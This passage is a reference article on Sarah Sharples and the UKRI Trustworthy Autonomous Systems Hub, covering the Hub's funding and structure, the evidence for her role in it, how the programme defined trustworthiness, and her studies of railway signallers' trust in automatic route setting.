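# Sarah Sharples and the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub

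## The Hub and the record of Sharples's role

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (the TAS Hub) was a British research centre run jointly by the universities of Southampton and Nottingham and King's College London from September 2020 to August 2024. It coordinated a £33 million national programme on technologies such as driverless cars, drones and decision-making software. The money came from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), a public body that funds research. Sarah Sharples was a professor of human factors at Nottingham when the Hub began, and in July 2021 she became Chief Scientific Adviser at the Department for Transport. She is also described as one of the Hub's co-investigators. This may well be right, but no public document confirming it has been found, and the nearest match concerns a different Nottingham institute.

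A co-investigator is a researcher named on a grant who shares responsibility for the work with the principal investigator. Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how to design systems around what people can and cannot do, such as how quickly a driver can take back control. An autonomous system senses its environment and makes decisions with little or no human control.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness means the properties of a system, and of those who build and run it, that justify that reliance. People can easily trust a system more or less than it merits. For example, a driver who reads email while a lane-keeping system steers trusts it too much, and one who switches off a dependable emergency brake trusts it too little. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do.

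### Money and structure

King's College London, a partner in the Hub, announced it on 4 June 2020 in *Building trust in Autonomous Systems* (2020). The University of Nottingham, another partner, followed on 8 June with *Nottingham experts join drive to develop Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). The idea came from the Big Ideas initiative of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a council within UKRI. UKRI funded the £33 million programme from its Strategic Priorities Fund, and EPSRC managed it and allocated £12 million to the Hub. Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, directed the Hub. Derek McAuley, professor of digital economy, led the Nottingham team and also directed Horizon, the university's digital economy research institute. More than 60 outside partners signed up, including the BBC, Boeing, Siemens and Thales.

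Accounts of the Hub's budget differ. Nottingham repeated the £12 million figure in November 2020, but Eike Schneiders's *Selected projects*, a list of work that includes a research post on the Hub, gives £14,069,722. A later addition to the grant or a different way of counting university costs could explain the difference. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* lists EPSRC's funding for the King's part as £2,167,330 from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, about 18 per cent of the £12 million.

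Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub* describes the Hub's three programmes. The research programme was to build on existing British work and check that the funded projects together covered the fundamental questions. The advocacy and engagement programme brought in the public, government, charities and industry to help define good practice, assurance methods and policy. The skills programme trained future research leaders and produced open teaching material for people working in industry. All three programmes shared the aim of making autonomous systems trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice.

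The Hub also awarded its own grants, often small ones. Its pump-priming fund, meant to get new projects started, paid for a year of work from April 2021 on explaining autonomous systems to the public. Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Trust Me?* credits that project to nine people, including McAuley but not Sharples. Schneiders lists Hub grants that include £14,000 for a study of how far people rely on legal advice from language models and £18,149.50 for a system to assess pain from a patient's voice. Projects like these had their own investigators, so Hub funding alone does not show that everyone named on the main grant contributed to a result.

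Outside the Hub stood the nodes, separately funded research projects that each took one aspect of trustworthiness. The June 2020 plan had seven of them. Later that year UKRI announced six:

| Node | Leader | University |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
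| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Verifiability | Mohammed Reza Mousavi | Leicester |

Nottingham led none of the six nodes. Trust, the topic closest to Sharples's field, had its own node at Heriot-Watt in Edinburgh, so a finding about trust from the TAS programme may not have come from the Hub.

In February 2021, UKRI opened a separate £3 million call for research on responsibility, meaning who answers for what an autonomous system does (UKRI, 2021). It offered up to four grants of £400,000 to £700,000 each. Applicants had to bring together different disciplines, particularly the social sciences, arts and humanities, and the projects were to start on 1 January 2022 and last 30 months. The call may have been the missing seventh node in another form, but that is a guess based on the timing.

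### Where Sharples's name appears

Most of the Hub's early publicity named almost nobody, so Sharples's absence from it does not show whether she was a co-investigator. Nottingham's June 2020 announcement described a team from computing, engineering, law, medicine, psychology and sociology, but named only McAuley. Sharples worked in the engineering faculty and so fits that description, as do many of her colleagues. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* named no investigator except Ramchurn. The University of Nottingham's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020), a project page from July 2020, lists three universities as the "project team" and the computer scientist Joel Fischer as the contact.

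Fuller lists exist for the other two partners. The King's project record names Luc Moreau as lead investigator with ten co-investigators, all from King's. The University of Southampton's project page lists Ramchurn with eleven other researchers, all from Southampton. Neither list would include a Nottingham professor, but together they name 23 people before anyone at Nottingham is counted. In a team that large, a co-investigator might have shaped a whole strand of research or contributed little more than their name and a few days a year, and the title alone does not show which. Southampton's list also includes Neville Stanton, a professor of ergonomics and human factors whose interests include vehicle automation. The Hub therefore had a senior human factors specialist whatever Sharples's position was, so its human factors work cannot be assumed to be hers.

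The Hub roles of other people at Nottingham are better documented than Sharples's. The University of Nottingham's *Murray Goulden Co-I on newly announced Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub* (2020), a notice posted in November by its Institute for Science and Society, identifies Goulden as a co-investigator. Fischer's University of Nottingham profile lists him as the Hub's research director. No similar notice about Sharples has turned up, but this is only weak evidence that she had no role, because other departments may not have posted such notices.

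When Sharples got the government post, Horizon Digital Economy Research's *Professor Sarah Sharples to become Transport Chief Scientific Adviser* called her a "Horizon Co-Investigator". An older author biography at The Conversation describes her as "a CI" in the Horizon institute. Horizon and the Hub were separate bodies, but McAuley directed Horizon and led Nottingham's part in the Hub, and Horizon hosted a page about the Hub on its website. A reader could easily mistake a Horizon co-investigator for a Hub co-investigator. It is not known whether anyone did, and Sharples could also have been both.

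Her official biographies do not mention the Hub. The University of Nottingham's *Sarah Sharples* covers her long programme of research for Network Rail, the owner of Britain's railway infrastructure, and her work in healthcare and manufacturing. The Department for Transport's *Professor Sarah Sharples* gives more detail about her EPSRC work, noting that she leads the Connected Everything Network Plus, a research network, and that she founded and co-directs the Horizon Centre for Doctoral Training. These omissions carry more weight than an omission from a press release, because the department's biography mentions other EPSRC work. But it mentions only work that Sharples led or founded, and a short biography would probably leave out a shared place on a large grant.

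Her publication list does not establish her role in the Hub either. None of the 20 most recent titles in the University of Nottingham's *Professor Sarah Sharples's Outputs*, dated 2019 to 2025, refers to the Hub. Two deal with the remote operation of automated vehicles, where a person at a distance supervises or assists the car. This is well within the Hub's subject, but a paper's subject does not show who funded it. Funders are normally named in the acknowledgements.

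The Hub's senior posts are well documented by the end of its life. The UKRI TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), the programme for a two-day event in London in March 2024, lists Ramchurn as director, Carmine Ventre of King's as deputy director, Michael Boniface of Southampton as impact director and Fischer as research director. Jack Stilgoe of University College London chaired the transport panel, whose members came from universities and the Law Commission, and the self-driving company Wayve gave a separate talk. Sharples, by then nearly three years into her post as the government's chief adviser on transport science, is not among the speakers, so she probably did not have a prominent role in the Hub at that date. Her absence is weak evidence about her role in 2020, when the grant began, and many of the Hub's other investigators did not speak either.

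EPSRC's entry for the grant, reference EP/V00784X/1, could settle whether Sharples was a Hub co-investigator, since the council's grant records normally name investigators. Until someone checks that entry or an archived Hub staff list, the claim that she was is unconfirmed, but it has not been shown to be false.

### The dates

Sharples finished her PhD in 1999 and was president of the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, the British professional body for her field, in 2015–16. Nottingham's biography lists three appointments that ended in 2021. Since 2018 she had been the university's pro-vice-chancellor for equality, diversity and inclusion and people, and a member of EPSRC's council. Since 2016 she had also been a non-executive director of the Transport Systems Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre that later became part of the Connected Places Catapult.

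Sharples joined the Department for Transport in July 2021 on secondment from Nottingham, keeping her university post. The Hub had started in September 2020. If she was on the grant from the start, she had about ten months of the four-year project before moving to government, and she was also a member of the university's senior management during that time. The Hub was still setting itself up for much of this period. It held a kick-off meeting for its first "agile" projects in February 2021, and the *Trust Me?* work began only in April.

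It is unknown whether any Hub role ended when Sharples moved to the Department for Transport, because none of the biographies gives a start or end date for one. A researcher on secondment can stay on a grant, and according to the department's own account, Sharples led the Connected Everything network while serving as the department's adviser. She therefore kept at least one EPSRC commitment after July 2021, and there is no reason to assume that she dropped all the others.

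Sharples sat on the council of EPSRC while EPSRC was managing the TAS programme, and she then advised ministers whose brief includes automated vehicles. These posts put her in a good position to know about the Hub, but they are not evidence that she was involved in the award or that the Hub's research reached the department through her. Either claim would need support from minutes, correspondence or a published acknowledgement.

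Sharples left Nottingham for the University of Manchester in September 2025. She is vice-president and dean of the Faculty of Science and Engineering there, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Professor Sarah Sharples*. The Hub's successor is Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a UKRI programme that Schneiders puts at £26,768,601 and in which Fischer is a co-investigator. The profile on RAi UK's website, *Professor Sarah Sharples FREng PhD PGCAP CErgHF FIEF FIET*, uses her Department for Transport title and the text of her government biography, and lists no position for her in RAi UK.

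## How the Hub defined trustworthiness

The Hub wanted autonomous systems to be "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice". Horizon Digital Economy Research's launch text gives two ways of judging a system, through "objective processes of systematic assurance and certification" and through the "more subjective lens of users, industry, and the public". Assurance means gathering evidence that a system does what it should. Certification is a formal decision, usually by an outside body, that the evidence is good enough.

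If public opinion helps decide whether a system is trustworthy, as this wording implies, then a safe car becomes less trustworthy just because everyone fears it, and the two halves of the formula are no longer separate. Public opinion makes more sense as evidence of trustworthiness. Cyclists may notice that a car passes too close long before a certifier thinks to test for it, though they may be wrong about how often it happens.

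The papers discussed in this section show what the Hub and its partner projects meant by trustworthiness, which a human factors study in the programme would have had to measure or improve. Sharples is not an author of any of them.

### One car, four cases

A manufacturer might sell a car as able to drive itself on motorways. If the car does this safely and its owners use the feature only there, it is both trustworthy and trusted, which is what the Hub wanted. Some crashes will still happen. Owners may also grow careless after a year without problems and use the feature on country lanes, where nobody has tested it, or a software update may change how the car behaves.

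Now suppose the car is just as safe but its owners do not trust it. They drive themselves and have crashes the car would have avoided, or they grab the wheel during a manoeuvre it was handling well. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, by Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, explains that users may not trust a technically sound system if they cannot assess what it can do. More testing will not help these owners unless they can see and understand the results.

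The worst case is a car that is trusted but not trustworthy. If it often fails to detect a stationary lorry and its owner trusts it enough to read email, the last safeguard, a person watching the road, is gone. Misplaced trust also tends not to last. In *What is the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub) anyway?*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2020, Ramchurn, the Hub's director, told Riley that people expect a system to be more intelligent than it is and start to distrust it when it falls short. Some may then refuse a better car later.

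If the owners of the faulty car leave the feature off, the car is neither trustworthy nor trusted. Their distrust is correct and protects them, but they don't get the hoped-for benefits, and pedestrians are still at risk from anyone who does switch the feature on. The maker can repair the car or improve its reputation. If it improves only the reputation, owners will trust a car that is still faulty, as the driver with the email did.

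People can also trust each other too little or too much. The chapter *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* reports that economic productivity peaks when the average citizen's trust in a generic person is 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. People who trust less miss opportunities, and people who trust more are cheated more often. The chapter raises the question of whether machines should aim for the same level, but there is little reason to think they should, because the right amount of trust in a car depends on the particular car.

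### Writing requirements that someone can test

In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*, Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn (2022) give the Hub's definition of a trustworthy system as one whose design, engineering and operation ensure that it produces positive outcomes and mitigates potentially harmful ones. They add that trustworthiness can depend on explanation, robustness, verification, security, regulation and human values, among other things. When Riley asked whether the Hub was working towards a certificate for trustworthy systems, Ramchurn said that many people wanted one and that the Hub meant to define best practice, but that a thoroughly tested technology might still not work once people were making decisions around it. Any certificate would also need to state what it certified.

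The definition covers operation as well as design, so a well-designed car with a badly run control room would fail it. But it does not specify who must benefit or how much harm may remain. A car that reduced total deaths but killed more cyclists could therefore pass or fail, depending on who assessed it.

In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022), Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues use the same definition, citing Naiseh and colleagues, and ask how to turn it into specifications. A specification is a definitive description of a system, detailed enough for engineers to build or check it. The paper grew out of a workshop at the TAS programme's All Hands Meeting in September 2021. TAS Node in Functionality's *How do you specify for an autonomous system to be trustworthy?* credits researchers from all six nodes and the Hub, so this was joint work across the programme, not just the Hub's.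 The 2022 version acknowledges seven grants, which do not include the Hub's. Abeywickrama and colleagues published the final version in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in January 2024.

The paper sorts autonomous systems by how many machines are involved and whether they work with people:

| Setting | Examples | What is hard to specify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One machine | Self-driving cars, drones | Acceptable driving; situations outside a drone's training |
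| Many machines | Robot swarms | Group behaviour that nobody programmed directly |
| A machine helping a person | Care robots, medical diagnosis | The person's state of mind; models whose workings are hidden |
| Many machines working with people | Disaster relief | Cooperation with different emergency workers; security of shared data |

Driving is a good example of the difficulty. Rule 163 of the Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. A human examiner can judge whether a learner did this. A test for a car's software needs a more exact criterion, perhaps a distance, and the right distance varies with the speed of both vehicles. The Code also asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether a car has obeyed this rule depends partly on what the other driver does, and any assumption about that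 driver can be wrong.

Requirements can also conflict. Abeywickrama and colleagues imagine a self-driving car in a busy market square, with people wandering across its path. Waiting for the way to clear is safest, but the car might never move. Creeping forward gets it through but is less safe. They conclude that "optimal safety does not imply optimal trust".

Another of their examples is a warehouse robot whose only rule is never to hit a wall. The engineers give the rule to a program that designs controllers automatically, and the program reports that no controller can satisfy it. The engineers haven't specified that walls stay still, so the program allows for a wall that moves and hits the robot. A human worker would never need to be told that walls don't move. The same kind of gap in a car's specification would be much harder to spot.

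Most methods also fix the requirements before a system goes into service, which is a problem for systems that learn. Abeywickrama and colleagues name six aviation standards and regulations and say that none covers the machine-learning systems now being developed for drones. They want new standards that allow certification to continue while a system is running. Users change too, so a powered mobility aid for a disabled child has to adjust its help as the child's skills develop.

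A requirement that a system explain its decisions must also specify who the explanation is for and what that person will do with it. *Trustworthiness by design* (Moreau and Mousavi, 2024) gives the example of an automated loan decision. An explanation can help the applicant to correct something, and it can help the lender to show that it followed the rules, but these purposes may need different explanations.

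The paper lists problems rather than giving a finished specification, and its authors deliberately left formal versions for later. Six of its ten challenges match the topics of the programme's six nodes, because speakers on those topics identified them. Another group of experts might well have drawn up a different list. But the central difficulty seems real and has lasted. Máté and colleagues gathered 128 works for a rapid review in 2026 and found broad agreement on themes such as dependability and security, but still no mature framework against which engineers could measure autonomous systems.

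### Trust in the people behind the machine

The Hub funded Horizon's *Trust Me? (I'm an Autonomous Machine)*, a project about who else people depend on when they use an autonomous machine. In *Towards a master narrative for trust in autonomous systems*, Lindley, Green and colleagues (2023) call trust a "distributed concern", meaning that it consists of many relationships among users, companies, regulators and others, not just one between a person and a machine.

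The evidence comes from an online workshop, which Glenn McGarry of Nottingham wrote up in Horizon Digital Economy Research's report of December 2021. The workshop lasted about three and a half hours and had 22 participants, of whom 16 came from universities, five from industry and one from the media. The organisers put people from industry in each of the three break-out groups to keep the discussion close to real products. Each group drew a "trust map" of a system, showing the main issues, the people and organisations involved, and the links between them. The full group then condensed the maps into a few general statements. The researchers transcribed the discussions and analysed them together with the online whiteboards and an artist's sketch notes.

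One participant, a company's chief technology officer, described a service that might, for example, suggest a doctor because the user's friends trust that doctor. The user relies on the friends to be honest and on the software to choose the right friends. The friends rely on the company not to reveal why they needed a doctor. If the doctor is bad, the company can say that a friend made the recommendation and the software only passed it on. The participant conceded that this might be a poor excuse, since the software had decided whose opinion to show.

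Many drones carry cameras to avoid obstacles and delete each image after use, but another participant said people do not believe the images are deleted. No flight test could settle that doubt, because it is about the operator's honesty. The same is true of a self-driving car that records the street. Its passengers depend on the maker and its regulator as well as on the brakes, and the people it films have not agreed to depend on any of them.

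Responsibility is also spread across this network. A participant cited research suggesting that when something goes wrong in a system with a human supervisor, people tend to put more of the blame on the supervisor. A safety driver could therefore have good reason to distrust an arrangement that reassures passengers.

The workshop's method may have shaped its main finding, since people asked to map the actors around a system and the links between them will probably produce a network. The report also quotes the chief technology officer more than anyone else, so much of its argument rests on a single recommendation service. But the drone example doesn't depend on the mapping exercise or the officer's quotations, and Máté and colleagues make a similar point independently. They argue that people's trust in a system depends partly on their trust in the institutions responsible for it, a link that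 existing lists of requirements seldom spell out.

### Trustworthiness as a legal duty

The law can turn some of these relationships into duties. In *Legal Provocations for HCI*, Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022) examine the European Union's 2021 draft AI Act. HCI (human-computer interaction) is the study of how people use computers. McGarry and Crabtree also worked on *Trust Me?*, but *Legal Provocations for HCI* does not acknowledge the Hub's grant. It acknowledges a different grant, which also supported *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*. The paper probably belongs to the node on governance and regulation, because Edinburgh led that node and Urquhart was at Edinburgh.

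They argue that the draft treated trustworthiness as managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company offering a high-risk system had to check its data for bias, test the system against foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, and monitor it after sale. The draft spread responsibility along the supply chain. Importers and distributors had to make checks, and users had to stop using a system and report it after a serious incident. A firm that sold someone else's system under its own name, or substantially modified it, took on the original provider's duties.

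This looks much like the network from the workshop with legal obligations added, but the public is largely missing. The draft defined "user" to exclude people acting in a personal capacity and gave citizens no rights of their own, although other laws, such as data protection law, might still protect them. A company could therefore meet all its duties under the draft without dealing with the public, whose trust the Hub hoped to earn.

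Urquhart and colleagues also argue that many researchers had misread the law's transparency requirements. The draft required that a person overseeing a system be able to interpret its output, avoid over-relying on it, override it and stop the system. Explanation was meant to support those steps, and they write that "Action not explanation is imperative". This is a useful correction, but explanation still matters. Understanding the automation mattered most to the railway signallers in Sharples's earlier research, and an operator who does not understand a system may not know when to stop it.

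The paper expresses doubt that compliance is enough. A company could follow every engineering step and still build something that violates people's rights and is therefore untrustworthy by definition. The paper interprets a draft of the Act, which has since become law in amended form, and offers no evidence about how designers responded to the draft.

### Trust for the sake of adoption

Horizon Digital Economy Research's launch text opens by saying that public opinion can have "dramatic effects on industrial sectors", with GM crops and fracking among its examples. It then says that autonomous systems must be trustworthy if their benefits are to be realised. This can be read as treating public distrust as a threat to an industry, and trust as the means of getting the product adopted. But whether the public was wrong about GM crops or fracking is disputed, and if people have good reasons to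 distrust a system, raising their trust makes them worse off.

It would be unfair to conclude too much from one sentence, and the University of Nottingham's July 2020 version of the text doesn't mention GM crops or fracking. But the concern with adoption appears elsewhere. Horizon introduced *Trust Me?* by saying that the gap between expert and public understanding might affect the "acceptability and adoption" of autonomous systems. Heriot-Watt University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* describes research by the separate Trust node on making robots more transparent so that they can "instil trust" in their users. Ramchurn told Riley that the media's focus on dramatic failures harms research and innovation, and that public perception "may be wrongly guided sometimes".

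RSA's *What's trust got to do with it?* argues against this way of thinking. It claims that organisations often pursue trust because they want the public to accept what they do, and that many such efforts are wasted. It recommends that organisations work on their own conduct, because they cannot control their reputation. A carmaker following this advice would aim to publish and fix its failures, and would not treat better poll numbers as success.

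The Hub's own work offers a partial reply. It defines trustworthiness by outcomes and harms, so a popular but dangerous car would not qualify. In the same interview, Ramchurn said the programme should openly discuss difficult questions, including whether to allow "killer robots" and who should decide. He wanted public views to inform what researchers studied. The *Trust Me?* workshop also took distrust seriously, recording worries about privacy and blame that a publicity campaign would not remove.

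This reply is fairly convincing for the research and less so for the launch material. Ramchurn's question about weapons is the closest example in these sources of a case where it might be right not to build the system at all. The material on cars and drones is mostly about how to earn trust, with little on what should happen if well-informed people still refuse.

The workshops could not have answered that question, because their participants were mainly experts. Such workshops are a good way to find problems that a single discipline would miss, such as the moving wall or the drone's deleted pictures. They cannot show how common a worry is among the public, or whether meeting a requirement would make anyone safer or change how much they trust a system. Experts may also have different concerns from everyone else. UKERC's *Public Views on Connected Autonomous Vehicles* found that people's priorities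 for these vehicles differed from those of policy-makers and developers.

Naiseh and colleagues ran a workshop on training at the same September 2021 meeting. Forty experts came to the opening session, but only 14 stayed to work on the recommendations, and the organisers worried about why the rest had left. The group's draft list of technical skills included human factors, Sharples's field.

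## What Sharples's rail studies found about trust

Sharples's research on trust in automation was about railway signallers and the software that routes trains for them. Network Rail and EPSRC funded the work, which predates the Hub by about ten years. EPSRC later managed the TAS programme, but this funding was separate. Nora Balfe did the fieldwork for a doctorate at Nottingham, which Sharples supervised with John Wilson. Balfe (2010), in *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*, describes three years of working full time at Network Rail's headquarters and 89 visits to signal boxes.

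The three published two journal papers from this work, in 2014 and 2018, with Balfe as first author of both. Neither paper separates the authors' contributions, so the findings are joint work. The observations in the 2018 paper already appear in the thesis, so they show how signallers worked in 2010 or earlier.

### What the software decides

A signaller controls which trains may enter each section of track, normally one at a time. Interlocking, a safety mechanism that dates from the 1800s, prevents anyone from setting two routes that conflict. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) takes over the routine part of the job. It downloads the timetable each day and sets the route ahead of each train as it arrives in the area. ARS came into use at Liverpool Street in London around 1989, and by 2010 it was running in 11 signalling centres.

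When trains run late and two of them need the same piece of track, ARS estimates the delay that each choice would cause, using the trains' priority, how late they already are and where they are due to go next. It sets the route that should cause the least delay. The signaller watches the screens, deals with trains that are missing from the timetable data, and steps in when ARS seems about to set a poor route.

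ARS carries out each decision as soon as it makes it, so it has no plan to show signallers in advance. This makes it difficult for them to step in at the right time. They can query ARS on a separate screen, but Balfe found that the answers were not always informative, particularly for those who did not fully understand how ARS decides. Signallers therefore have to predict its choices from experience.

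Signallers can intervene by setting a route before ARS does, taking a single train out of ARS, or disabling ARS over part of the track. They can also put a "reminder" on a signal, which stops ARS setting any route to or from it. Reminders are meant to protect blocked track, but signallers often use them just to control which routes ARS sets. They rarely switch ARS off altogether, and when they do, it is mostly during extreme disruption.

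The interlocking still applies whatever ARS does, so a poor choice should normally cause delays of minutes rather than deaths. That limits the comparison with a driverless car, where a wrong decision can kill someone before the driver reacts.

### Ninety minutes at the workstation

Most earlier research on trust in automation took place in laboratories, where volunteers, often students, ran a simulated factory such as a pasteurisation plant. Their trust depended mainly on how reliable and competent the automation was. In *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson examined whether this held for experienced staff running real trains.

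Balfe watched 21 signallers over 24 sessions at eight workstations, two each at the York, Liverpool Street, Ashford and Tyneside signalling centres. All 21 were men with at least five years' experience of ARS. Each session ran from 4.30 to 6 pm, and Balfe recorded what the signaller was doing every five seconds. A second researcher who tried the coding scheme agreed with Balfe 80 per cent of the time.

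On average the signallers spent 48 per cent of their time only monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on "quiet time", such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea. Planning and communications took up most of the rest. But intervention ranged from 1 to 19 per cent of a session, and quiet time from 4 to 66 per cent, even though signallers at the same workstation were handling almost the same trains. No signaller left his workstation for three minutes or more.

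Signallers also monitored in two ways. They sat up and watched closely around the times when they intervened, and sat back when little seemed likely to happen. Balfe and colleagues suggest that this is a sensible way to save effort, since signallers often went straight from sitting back to intervening.

After the session, each signaller rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. One was "I trust ARS", and the others covered nine dimensions of trust from earlier research. The last column of the table gives the number of statements on which signallers who intervened a lot differed significantly from those who intervened little.

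| Dimension | What it means here | Statements | Differed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | ARS is available and works consistently | 3 | 1 |
| Robustness | It copes with varied circumstances | 1 | 0 |
| Understandability | The signaller knows what it does, how and why | 3 | 2 |
| Competence | It does the job well | 3 | 0 |
| Feedback | It gives information on what it intends to do | 1 | 1 |
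| Dependability | The signaller can count on it | 1 | 0 |
| Personal attachment | The signaller likes using it | 1 | 0 |
| Predictability | The signaller can tell what it will do next | 3 | 1 |
| Faith | It will cope with situations it may not have met | 2 | 1 |
| Overall trust | "I trust ARS" | 1 | 1 |

Signallers' overall trust in ARS was neutral on average, and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. Everyone agreed that it performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, and most thought themselves more competent than the software. Even so, the signaller chose to work without it in only one of the 24 sessions. This looks like calibrated trust, with signallers relying on ARS where it performs well and taking over when it does not.

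To link the answers to behaviour, the researchers ranked each signaller against the others at the same workstation. After removing repeat sessions and two disrupted ones, they had 19 people and classed eight as low interveners and five as high. The two groups differed on seven statements, and the low interveners viewed ARS more favourably on all of them. Understanding stood out because two of the seven statements concerned it and the groups also differed on the combined score for its three statements. Signallers with more quiet time also found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in its decisions when they were unsure about them. The researchers found no measurable link between trust and how much a signaller monitored.

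Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding, more than reliability or competence, separated the signallers who intervened little from those who intervened a lot. They suggest that trust in real automation may be "fundamentally distinct" from trust in automation studied in the laboratory.

### Does understanding matter more than reliability?

The result probably does not mean that reliability matters less in real control rooms. The signallers all used the same system and agreed about how well it performed in normal running, so their views of its reliability could not explain why some intervened more than others. In a laboratory, researchers can make the machine fail more often for some volunteers than for others and measure the effect. Both findings could be true. People may need a machine to be reliable before they will use it at all, and once it is, how well they understand it may determine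 how much they interfere.

The statistics are also weak. Comparing two groups on 19 statements for each of monitoring, intervention and quiet time makes 57 tests, of which about three would be significant by chance. Nine were significant, which suggests some real link between attitudes and behaviour. But none of the nine survives a strict correction for the number of tests, so the ranking of understanding above the other dimensions is much less secure than the general link.

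One of the nine results is odd. Low interveners were more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, although ARS acts immediately and so has no planned actions to report. Perhaps they had learned to read the screens better. They may also have liked ARS more and rated it higher on every question, in which case the questionnaire did not clearly separate understanding from goodwill.

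The direction of cause is unclear because nobody assigned signallers at random to understand ARS well or badly. Signallers may leave the software alone because they understand it, or they may come to feel that they understand it after leaving it alone for years. The study recorded how well signallers thought they understood ARS but did not test what they knew. It also cannot show that intervening less was better, because some interventions will have prevented delays. The authors warn that people who feel they understand a system may become complacent about watching it.

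A single session may not reflect how a signaller usually behaves. The researchers happened to observe one signaller twice at the same workstation. Trains ran smoothly both times, but he intervened far more on one day than on the other, and the researchers could not explain why.

Still, the study has strengths that most laboratory work lacks. The signallers knew their system well, their mistakes would delay real passengers, and the researchers recorded what they did instead of asking them. Students who use a simulated plant for an afternoon have little time to understand it, so a laboratory study could easily miss an effect of understanding. The finding is a good reason to study understanding further, but it comes from one system in one industry.

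### Three levels of automation in a simulator

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2014), in *Impact of automation*, tested how ARS affects workload and performance. The experiment helps explain why signallers keep using software they only partly trust, although it did not measure trust itself.

Six signallers from a large London signal box each did three half-hour runs on a training simulator that works just like a real workstation. In one run they set every route by hand. In another they used ARS, and in the third they used auto-routes, a simpler form of automation that sends every train down a fixed path until the signaller cancels it. The order of the runs varied between signallers. Halfway through each run the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, and the signaller had to send trains around it.

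The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. The simulator scored their performance by how closely the trains kept to the timetable.

| Automation | Workload before closure | Workload after closure | Performance over whole run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

Workload fell with each increase in automation. Performance was clearly better with either form of automation than with none, but the difference between ARS and auto-routes was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. ARS gave the most consistent scores. Balfe and colleagues conclude that the simpler system may offer much of the benefit at lower cost.

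The platform closure raised workload most under ARS, by nearly two points compared with just over one at the other levels. Signallers who had been less involved had to work out what was happening and take over. Human factors researchers call automation "clumsy" when it helps most in quiet periods and least when people are busy. But workload after the closure was still lowest with ARS, because the software kept setting routes elsewhere while the signaller dealt with the blocked platform.

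This fits what the signallers in the other study told Balfe. They could believe that ARS handled disruption badly and still be glad of its help with trains the disruption did not affect. Signallers divided the work by using extra reminders to control the software. They spent about 14 seconds on average placing reminders under ARS, compared with three seconds or less at the other levels, although the same platform was closed each time.

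Staff shortages kept the sample to six signallers, and the authors acknowledge that the study had little statistical power. Each signaller worked at all three levels, which removes differences between people from the comparison. But each run lasted only half an hour, so the study cannot show what happens over a shift of several hours, when delays spread and signallers tire. The simulator also gave only one performance score per run, so it is unclear whether ARS improved punctuality during the disruption.

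### Later evidence from China and the Netherlands

The best later test of the finding about understanding is *Trust in the Automatic Train Supervision System* (2025), a survey of subway dispatchers in five Chinese cities. The dispatchers supervise trains through a system that monitors and controls the service. Of the 214 participants, 160 gave answers consistent enough to use. They had worked as dispatchers for 13 years on average. The researchers used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that simultaneously estimates how several factors affect one another.

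Dispatchers' knowledge of the system had no significant direct effect on their trust in it. Dispatchers who found the interface transparent, meaning they could see and anticipate what the system was doing, trusted the system more. So did those who thought the system had good back-ups and detected problems well. The paper notes the conflict with Balfe's result and suggests that the different methods, the larger sample and the complexity of dispatchers' work might explain it.

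The findings conflict less than they seem to. Dispatchers' knowledge affected how transparent they found the interface, and transparency affected trust, so knowledge may still affect trust indirectly. The questions also differed between the two studies. One of the Chinese questions was about thorough knowledge of the hardware and software, whereas the British ones were about what ARS does and why. A dispatcher can know little about the servers and still understand why the system is holding a train.

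The cities' systems also differed in logic and design, so dispatchers had real differences in quality to report. That may be why back-ups and fault detection mattered more to them than competence did to British signallers, who all used the same software. If so, the survey supports the view that reliability matters where it varies. However, dispatchers only reported how much they relied on the system and were not observed at work, a weakness the British study avoids.

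Trust also had no significant direct effect on how much dispatchers said they relied on the system in emergencies. In interviews, they described checking the same information through several channels when something went wrong. Balfe's observations were mostly of smooth running, so the link she found between trust and intervention may not hold in emergencies either.

Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) also provides a counterexample to the workload result. It covers automatic train operation, which drives trains rather than setting their routes. In a Dutch simulation, the system increased the workload of traffic and network controllers because the information it produced did not fit their existing software and procedures. ARS reduced work for the person who supervised it, whereas the Dutch system automated the driver's job and created extra work for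 controllers. A reduction in workload for one group of staff therefore may not extend to others.

### The same ideas in Sharples's lectures

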